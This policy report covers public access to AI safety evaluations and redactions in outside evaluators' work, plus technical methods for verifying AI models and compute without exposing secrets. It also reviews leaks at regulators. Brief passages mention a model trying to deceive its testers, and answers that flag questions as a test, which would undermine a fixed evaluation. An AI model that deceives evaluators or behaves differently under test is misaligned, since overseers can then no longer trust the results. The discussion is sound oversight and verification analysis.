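Section 41 does not normally cover a contract, because neither party "obtained" its terms from the other. In 2006 a tribunal ordered Derry City Council to release its agreement with Ryanair over the use of the city's airport, after weighing the public interest under section 43. A tribunal could likewise order the release of a contract between the UK AI Security Institute and a developer, although the government could also invoke the national security exemption. The developer would have no right of appeal under the Act, whereas a person who is refused information can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent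 regulator, and then go to a tribunal.

Regulation 1049/2001 gives any citizen or resident of the EU the right to request documents held by EU institutions, which normally have 15 working days to answer. An institution must refuse if release would undermine public security, defence or international relations, however strong the public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The person asking has to identify that interest specifically, and a general appeal to transparency is not enough.

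EU courts have treated safety evidence and investigation files differently. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice upheld a decision to release most of a report on a drug trial, because the company had not shown how releasing particular passages would harm it. In competition cases, the Court lets the Commission presume, without examining each document, that releasing its file would do harm. The AI Office will probably claim the same presumption for its investigations under the AI Act. If the courts agree, journalists may learn more about models the Office has only assessed than about models whose developers it suspects of breaking the law.

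American states have protected AI companies' information more strictly than that of most industries. California and New York both exempt incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use from their public-records laws, and California also exempts whistleblowers' reports. Officials do not have to show that releasing these documents would cause harm. By contrast, New York's ordinary exemption for company information applies only if release would cause substantial injury to the company's competitive position. From 2027, California will partly make up for its exemption with a yearly report of anonymised and combined information on incidents.

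### Review rules that only some companies have read

These exemptions are meant to protect companies' secrets and national security, but an administration can also use secrecy to hide its own rules. On 4 August 2026, officials showed the framework for voluntary model reviews under Executive Order 14409 to invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the officials did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

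Secrecy may also make the framework less effective. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described industry concerns that companies that had not seen the framework might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. Gold (2026) first reported, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House in September to publish the text. They argued in their letter that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and a small company cannot budget for a review or design a model to pass one if it cannot read the rules.

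The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Its complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. By 15 September the government had produced 132 pages but blacked out nearly all the text. Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

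Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework itself and its legal basis. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, said it would withhold all 60 pages of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the Vaughn index, which lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

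The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 to withhold the framework. It did not cite Exemption 4, so it is not claiming to protect a company's secrets. Exemption 5 protects advice and drafts that officials exchange before a decision, but not the rules an agency has decided to apply, as the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). If agencies now use the July text, Exemption 5 is a weak ground for withholding it, and showing the text to outside companies made that ground weaker. Exemption 1 is much stronger because judges rarely second-guess a decision to classify. Some of the framework may deserve that protection, such as the threshold at which a model's hacking abilities trigger a review. It is harder to see how the deadlines, or the duties of officials who handle a developer's model, would help an enemy.

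The administration has reportedly cut back on published test results as well. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The story relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman's published reply neither confirmed nor denied it. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for other agencies. A pause in publication does not suspend FOIA, so a journalist can still request a finished report, and Exemption 4 would not cover most of CAISI's own findings. But a judge's decision may take years, and the developer will have replaced the model by then.

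### What outside evaluators may publish

FOIA does not apply to private evaluators, so their agreements with developers determine what the public learns from their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, said that it had not changed its conclusions after OpenAI reviewed one of the evaluations METR did for the company, but warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. In a review of OpenAI's testing methods, METR (2025) removed a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. Drafts may contain real secrets, but changes between them can also show whether a company followed its evaluators' advice.

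In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Both companies had privately sought significant control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once.

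Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR's staff would have access similar to an employee's and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. But the company could still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

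The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later and examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers learn that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

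Secrecy can also change the impression a true statement gives. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with those estimates, but a reader could not have known how close to two they were. After reading the private version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

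OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR and three other organisations in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which the nonprofit controls its own report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This ban is harder to defend than a redaction, because it covers a whole class of findings, including ones that reveal nothing about how a model works. A company may keep a model internal because it considers the model too dangerous to release, which gives the public more reason to want the results. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access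 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### The companies' reply

Developers argue they cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

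The METR assessment illustrates this argument well. A detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research could help its rivals do the same, so those most worried about that speed have reason not to publish it. The companies' concern about leaks is also reasonable. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels and uses codenames for unreleased models, yet it disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models.

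The argument is much weaker against sharing material confidentially with a public body. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 27 November a committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for METR's full report or an explanation of each redaction. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the material could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a reason not to publish the material did not rule out sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

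Anthropic would still take a risk by sharing the report. British courts do not supervise what a parliamentary committee does with its evidence, so the company could not enforce a promise of secrecy. Letting a few MPs read the report at Anthropic's London office, without taking copies, would reduce the risk and still give them the evidence.

### How to keep secrecy claims narrow

A developer could give a reason for each redaction, as agencies do in a Vaughn index. METR already does part of this. Its agreement lets it disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them, and its assessment includes a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. A developer cannot always give detailed reasons,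 because a precise description of a secret may reveal it. But a label such as "chip count" or "training method" would usually be safe to publish, and would let readers see whether the company was withholding technical information or concealing a failure.

Time limits would suit redactions that protect training methods, since most methods lose their value within a few years. Such a redaction could expire after two years unless the developer gave a new reason to extend it. Model weights and details of a data centre's defences need longer protection because disclosing them remains dangerous for longer.

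Someone other than the developer should also be able to reject a claim. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's executives but not of the organisation whose secrets are at stake. A judge reading the file in private, or a regulator like the Information Commissioner, is better placed to be impartial. Either would need technical advice and would have to decide within weeks, before the model is out of date.

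Where the details must stay secret, an authority or evaluator can publish a summary. CAISI could report that a model's safeguards failed within a day but leave out the attack, and METR could give a range instead of an exact figure. The evaluator should write the summary and let the developer check it only for secrets, because a developer that writes its own can choose which side of a threshold to emphasise. OpenAI could accept such summaries for its internal models too. The public would then learn that a model had tried to deceive its testers, even if OpenAI never released the model or explained its training.

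## Checking compliance without handing over the secret

A summary can keep a secret from the public, but someone at the authority still has to read the original. Confidentiality-preserving verification can sometimes remove that need by letting an inspector confirm a fact about a model or data centre without learning the underlying secrets.

The table lists the main methods, from the simplest to the most demanding.

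| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What can still leak | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying through an interface | The inspector's questions | The model's answers | The questions, to the developer | Routine |
| Testing on the company's premises | Inspectors and their tests | Findings | Whatever inspectors remember; the tests, to the developer | Usable now |
| Sealed rooms and machines | The model and the test, on a computer with no outside connection | An agreed result | Anything that a hidden flaw in the machine lets out | Designs and early prototypes |
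| Secure hardware | Encrypted weights and an encrypted test | A result that both sides approved | Secrets exposed by flaws in the chip or the approved code | First pilots, on a small model |
| Cryptographic commitment (a fingerprint of a file) | The file | A short string of characters | The fact that the file has changed | Mature for files, experimental for data centres |
| Zero-knowledge proof (a mathematical proof that hides its inputs) | The model and a precise claim about it | Proof that the claim is true | The claim itself, and often the model's architecture | Research, with some early products |

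### Questions and visits

An evaluator can query a model through the same interface as a customer, for little more than the usual price. The developer reveals nothing that it does not already sell, but it can read every question. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that this worries evaluators because a high score no longer proves much if the test questions end up in a model's training data. The paper cites a study that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of 31 models.

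The interface also shows too little. It does not reveal models that a company uses only internally, as Baker and colleagues point out. If a safeguard fails, the model's answers alone don't show whether the developer designed it badly or somebody later removed it.

Testing on the company's premises gives inspectors deeper access while the weights stay in the building, much as the chemical weapons rules keep sensitive documents at the plant. The main burdens are travel and skilled staff time. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. But inspectors still remember what they read, and the developer may learn what the inspectors are testing for.

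### Sealed machines and the warhead problem

A sealed machine lets inspectors run a test without seeing the model. The developer loads the weights, the inspectors load their test, and the machine shows only the result that both sides agreed to release. Afterwards, the two sides can destroy its storage together. This requires a dedicated computer large enough to run the model, in a building that both sides can search and guard.

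Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same idea since the 1990s. To confirm that a container holds a real warhead, they need to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement could reveal how the warhead is built. An "information barrier" solves this by putting the detector and a simple computer inside a shielded box. The computer checks the measurement against agreed criteria, such as whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium, and lights a green or red lamp. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such equipment between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm warheads.

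The main difficulty is that host and inspector must both trust the box. The inspector worries that the host has rigged the lamp to turn green, while the host worries that the inspector has hidden a memory chip inside. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the host cannot safely let the inspector take it away to examine it. One remedy is to build several identical boxes from simple parts and let the inspector choose some at random to dismantle before the measurement. If two of ten boxes had been altered, dismantling five would have a 78 per cent chance of revealing at least one of them.

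This remedy works less well for AI, because running a large model requires some of the world's most complex chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that nobody can feasibly verify the entire structure of a finished chip of this kind, and that techniques that might do so would destroy it. They suggest a neutral data centre that rival states would build, maintain and guard together.

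*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that fast chips redo the computation in a room with no outside connection, while small, simple devices compare the results and control what leaves. Each side would secure the devices it depends on, so the two would not have to trust the same advanced chip. This seems more practical for rival governments, although they would still have to agree on the building.

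### Secure hardware and the first pilots

Secure hardware builds the sealed machine into a chip. Some processors can create an "enclave", a protected area that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties can use one:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses it to sign a fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave.
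2. The developer and the evaluator each check that this fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a company's proprietary model in August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test, which covered harmful content in a local context. Google could not see the questions or answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for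 first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the tests, had run a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, but that trial used only public material, so it put neither side's secrets at risk.

Even so, the evaluators had to trust Google. The model depended on some proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them, and here the cloud operator was also the company under test. That was acceptable for a voluntary pilot, but a regulator investigating Google would want a different host.

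Enclaves add little overhead on modern AI chips. Trask and colleagues put it below 5 per cent, though they took the figure from a 2023 article by the chip designer NVIDIA rather than measuring it in the pilot. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that checking the identity of the hardware and software took about 1.2 seconds, and that its additional checks made up about 1 per cent of that time. Enclaves on ordinary processors perform far worse. When *Attestable Audits* (2025) used one to test a model with eight billion parameters, the test ran 100 times slower than on an AI chip and cost 21.7 times as much. According to Trask and colleagues, the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

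Model size remains a problem. The pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 such chips just to hold its weights at two bytes each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that protected computing did not yet work across several AI chips, and concluded that checks strong enough for a regulator or treaty still needed research.

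Commercial use is further ahead. Microsoft already offers a service that runs language models in protected hardware (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). A proposed standard would lock weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026). NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect developers' intellectual property.

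### Fingerprints that inspectors can check later

A cryptographic commitment lets an authority check a file later without keeping a copy. A standard formula turns two terabytes of weights into a 64-character string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the weights from the string.

Suppose a developer deposits this fingerprint with the authority on the day of a safety test. A year later, inspectors visit and use the developer's own machines to calculate the fingerprint of the model now in use. If the two fingerprints match, the model has not changed. At one gigabyte per second, the calculation takes a little over half an hour, and the software is free.

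A match does not prove that customers are served this model. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would sign a model's answers to tie them to a particular set of weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI. A mismatch does not prove wrongdoing either, because developers update their models for ordinary reasons.

Short pieces of information need extra protection. If a developer fingerprinted only the number of chips in a data centre, anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible number and look for a match. The developer therefore adds a long random number before making the fingerprint, and reveals the random number only when the inspector checks.

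Commitments could also cover everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would fingerprint this traffic and send only the fingerprints to the inspector, while the developer kept the original data. The inspector could then pick some fingerprints at random, and the developer would have to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in 1,000 were false, a random sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record 96 per cent of the time, however much traffic there was.

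The design addresses the trust problem of the nuclear box because neither side has to trust the other's processor. A passive glass splitter copies the light in the cable that carries fingerprints to the inspector, so the developer can check that only fingerprints leave. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The developer would also have to pay to store its traffic for as long as the agreement required.

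### Proofs that reveal only the claim

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model behind a deposited fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular question, without revealing the weights. The protection comes from mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds.

Producing the proof is the slow part, because the developer has to translate the model's calculations into exact equations and account for every intermediate value. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) review how long proofs take and report that one system needed just over 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (pieces of text, often words or parts of words) once. Proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) took two to four minutes for models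 with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to a 100-day training run, proving every step on the same chips would take more than 270 years.

Proofs about finished models are becoming practical faster. In the fastest result in the review, a company reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip. At that speed, proving the answers in a safety test with 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 26 hours.

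A developer can also prove that the finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on examples the auditor chooses, which takes less computation than proving every step of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes this approach for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The developer computes a commitment to the weights once, when it publishes the model, and can reuse it in later audits. Xia and colleagues report that the calculations the system covers took about two minutes for the largest model. This is the sum of separate measurements on synthetic data, so a complete audit could take longer.

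Most zero-knowledge proof systems also round the model's numbers before proving anything, so the proof may apply to a slightly different model from the one customers use. MIRI's design therefore relies on sealed rooms at first, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs only if they mature enough to be the better choice.

### What one number reveals about a training run

An authority can also limit what it learns by asking for less. Suppose a treaty requires developers to declare how much computing went into each model. For a language model, the usual estimate is:

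**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to adjust the model. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This is just above the threshold used in both California's SB 53 and Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US bill that also counts later fine-tuning.

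If the developer reports only the total, the inspector can apply the threshold without learning the number of parameters or training tokens. A model with half a trillion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would have the same total as one with two trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens.

The inspector can check the total against the developer's declaration of chip use. If each chip performs an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run needs 3 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 35,000 chips for 100 days. If the data centre had 50,000 chips running throughout that period, the developer would have to explain what the other 15,000 were doing.

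One more number can reveal the rest. Suppose another form, about storage security, asks for the size of the weights file, and the developer answers two terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the model has a trillion parameters. Dividing the total by six trillion then gives 20 trillion training tokens, although neither form asked about training data. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those the file size would be misleading.)

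Even the total alone lets a rival roughly estimate the model's size. If the rival assumes that the developer used between 10 and 100 tokens per parameter, the total implies a model with between 0.45 and 1.4 trillion parameters. Dividing the total by the declared chip-seconds also gives the effective speed per chip. If the chip can theoretically perform 10^15 operations per second, the developer is achieving 40 per cent of that, which competitors would like to know. A sealed machine could compare the figures and report only whether they agree.

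The inspector still needs evidence of the speed. At 3 × 10^14 operations per second, the same 35,000 chips would perform only about 9 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is below the threshold. Re-running a short, randomly chosen part of the job in a sealed machine would check the speed.

Electrical measurements can help inspectors check compliance without exposing any code or weights. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip running a small model. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, sensors on 35,000 chips would raise about 4,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals before they investigated. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain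 Covert Compute?* (2026), a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work took place. Inspectors would also need another method, such as re-running part of the work.

### How close these tools are to use

The main surveys of verification methods agree that the technology is promising but unfinished. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, concluded in 2025 that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. One layer uses security features inside AI chips, and two use network taps and sensors outside the chips. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence and staff interviews, and only these three could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

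Scher and Thiergart likewise found that most methods need years of research, but they are more willing to rely on inspectors in the meantime. They would use secure hardware to run only code that both sides approve, but they warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. By contrast, Baker and colleagues look mainly at methods that could protect models, data and code from the start. They limit their proposals to computing on thousands of chips over several months, which would exempt small users.

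The timing of a treaty therefore matters a great deal to developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to AI chips, and lists leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's risks. If governments adopted such a treaty soon, inspections would begin before the tools that could limit what inspectors see were ready.

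Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that a treaty might cover even secret military uses of AI, so their proposals have to protect state secrets as well as company ones. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after roughly five years of serious effort. New features inside chips would take years to spread, while separate devices might take only months of focused work to design and install.

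Engineers have since begun to build parts of these systems. In July 2026, employees of leading AI developers said in a statement that the world still lacked the tools to pace AI progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026). The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs declared work on a rack of NVIDIA chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to break verification systems and publishes both its failures and its successes.

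Lucid Computing is one of the builders, and its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* rates several parts of the re-running method as "not on track", including the security of the servers that would handle developers' code. Attack tests on the method have not started, and the company wants to complete them for key components within 18 months. The servers would hold the secrets that the method is supposed to protect, so developers have good reason to wait for the test results before they rely on it.

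A company that cooperates with a pilot may be protecting its future business as well as its secrets. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026), David (in Somerville) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that verification tools would allow them to reopen.

### What a fixed test misses

A narrow result protects secrets by leaving out almost everything, including problems nobody thought to look for. Suppose an enclave tests a model with 500 questions about nerve agents and reports only that it passed, even though several of the model's answers identify the questions as a test. An evaluator would doubt the result after reading those answers, but couldn't detect the problem from the word "pass" alone. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff evaluated the answers themselves, which revealed more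 about the model but gave them a chance to notice something unexpected.

An agreement could set out in advance how inspectors get wider access when something looks wrong. They might first receive only a score, then the full answers, and finally permission to examine the model on the developer's premises. Harack and colleagues raise the similar possibility of people stepping in when automated checks give ambiguous results. The EU can already require access to weights if a narrower test is not enough, but a treaty body would need its member states to grant it that power. If it lacked that power, a developer could pass a fixed test and then refuse to answer any follow-up questions.

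A yes-or-no answer is also useful only if the question tests for the right thing. A developer may prove that it used fewer than 10^26 operations and still have built a dangerous model. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed every eight months, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 1.5 × 10^25 in two years, far below the threshold. Baker and colleagues also distinguish between verifying a technical rule and knowing whether the rule achieves its purpose. An authority would have to review its thresholds regularly, however reliable the proofs were.

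When a test is secret, the developer has to let code it cannot read examine its model. The software in the Google pilot partly solves this problem. It can hide parts of either side's code while checking that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. This check shows that the test cannot leak the weights, but not that it measures what the evaluator claims. Harack and colleagues call for research on "meta-evaluations", which would check whether a private test does what its author says.

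Answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret. If a rival knows that a model has between 0.1 and 10 trillion parameters, the answers to ten well-chosen questions of the form "Is it larger than this?" would narrow the number to within half a per cent. An agreement should therefore limit how many questions inspectors may ask about the same fact, and apply that limit to the combined total from all authorities that share their results.

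## Leaks and break-ins at authorities that held company data

Technical methods can reduce how much company information an authority receives, but regulators will still hold some secrets. Several have lost control of files they had a duty to protect. The best-documented cases involve company earnings, bank supervision, chemical plants, vaccines and weapons inspections. None is known to have exposed model weights, but some exposed data similar to what AI regulators collect.

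| Authority | Kind of data | Cause | When the authority noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 2016 | Unpublished company earnings | Outside attack, for profit | In 2016, but its chairman heard only in August 2017 |
| European Medicines Agency (EMA), 2020 | Vaccine files and staff emails | Outside attack | By December 2020; start of the intrusion unclear |
| US bank regulator (OCC), 2023–25 | Emails about banks' finances | Outside attack, motive unknown | After about 21 months |
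| US chemical-security tool, January 2024 | Plants' security plans | Outside attack, motive unknown | Within three days |
| European Commission, March 2026 | Emails, databases and contracts | Outside attack through a compromised security tool | After five days |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 2012 | Experts' contact details | Outside attack, with release as protest | Unclear; the theft came months before publication |
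| OPCW, April 2018 | None | Attempted attack by Russian military intelligence | Dutch intelligence stopped it before any access |
| OPCW, 2018–19 | Evidence from an inspection in Syria | Insiders | It opened an inquiry after a website published a document |

### Break-ins at four regulators

The SEC publishes US companties' financial reports in a database called EDGAR. Companies can submit a test filing first to check that the system will accept the real one. In charges against nine defendants, the SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker got past EDGAR's login controls in 2016 and copied test filings that contained real earnings. Traders then allegedly traded shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October, making at least $4.1 million.

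The companies did not need to send real figures in test filings. Treasury & Risk (2017) reported that many ignored advice on these filings, and that one person who often submitted them could not recall removing sensitive information.

The SEC's technical staff repaired the software flaw in 2016 and reported it to the Department of Homeland Security, but the news did not reach the agency's leaders. In *Testimony on “Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission”*, Clayton (2017), the chairman, told senators that he had learned of the intrusion in August 2017 through an investigation by the enforcement division. Piwowar (2017), a commissioner throughout this period, said in *Statement on Cybersecurity* that he also first heard of it that year. The SEC then hired more security staff and tightened its rules on when to alert senior officials.

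The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, took much longer to find its intruder. In February 2025 Microsoft warned the OCC of unusual activity between staff mailboxes and a service account, a type of account that software uses for routine tasks, which had administrator privileges. The intruder had access to about 150,000 emails in roughly 103 mailboxes, going back to May 2023, according to a draft letter to Congress and people familiar with the matter cited in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025).

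In its first public notice, the OCC (2025) said that the incident involved a "limited number" of accounts and that there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector. Six weeks later it told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information on banks' financial condition, and its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". The OCC reset every password and key on the system and increased its oversight of the contractor that managed its email.

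Nobody has publicly identified the attacker or shown what they did with the emails. Chinese state hackers targeted two other parts of the US Treasury, the office that enforces sanctions and the committee that reviews foreign investments, according to SC Media's *Over 150K Treasury OCC emails compromised in almost two-year breach*. The committee receives confidential details of companies' planned deals.

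In January 2024, an intruder broke into an Ivanti remote-access device at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises other American bodies on computer security. Chemical plants had used CISA's online tool to report their dangerous chemicals, their weak points and their fences, locks and alarms. The intruder installed a program for running commands and returned to it several times over two days. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that investigators found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys where someone with that kind of access could not reach them.

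CISA wrote to the plants on 20 June, almost five months after the break-in (CISA, 2024). Journalists had reported the incident in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. If the intruder had copied a plant's security plan, the plant would have spent the spring not knowing that it should change its defences. An AI regulator that loses a description of a data centre's security would need to warn the operator within hours, before it knows for certain what the thief took.

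The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, disclosed a cyberattack in December 2020 while it was reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines. Mezher (2021) reported in *Cyberattack* that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna confirmed the attackers had accessed documents from their submissions. Some of the companies' documents appeared online in January 2021. EMA said its work continued normally.

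The attackers also published internal emails about the vaccine reviews, after altering some of them in a way that EMA said could undermine trust in vaccines. A secrecy rule cannot repair this harm. To prove that an email is a forgery, an agency may have to publish the real one, which could contain the secrets it was trying to protect. Someone who stole the AI Office's emails about a model could similarly alter them to make the evaluators seem more or less worried than they were.

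### Spies and insiders at international bodies

Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports in April 2018. Three days later they parked a hired car next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with an antenna under a jacket in the boot. They planned to break into the OPCW's wifi and capture its users' passwords. Dutch intelligence had been watching them, partly thanks to a tip from a partner service, and expelled them the same day, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*.

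The OPCW lost nothing, thanks more to its host country than to its own defences. An AI inspectorate would need a host with a similarly capable intelligence service. The officers had also bought train tickets to Switzerland, and one had researched a laboratory in Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. Outside laboratories and evaluators therefore need the same protection as the inspectorate, because a thief can choose which to target.

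The Russians may not have wanted industrial secrets. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England, though Dutch officials told reporters they did not know whether that was why the Russians targeted it, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*. A company's process diagrams on the same network would be at risk whatever the motive.

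The OPCW's most damaging leak came from people it had trusted. In April 2018, it sent a fact-finding team to Syria to investigate a suspected chemical attack in the town of Douma. In May 2019, ten weeks after the team's final report, a website published an inspector's unofficial engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found there. Critics used the assessment to attack the official findings.

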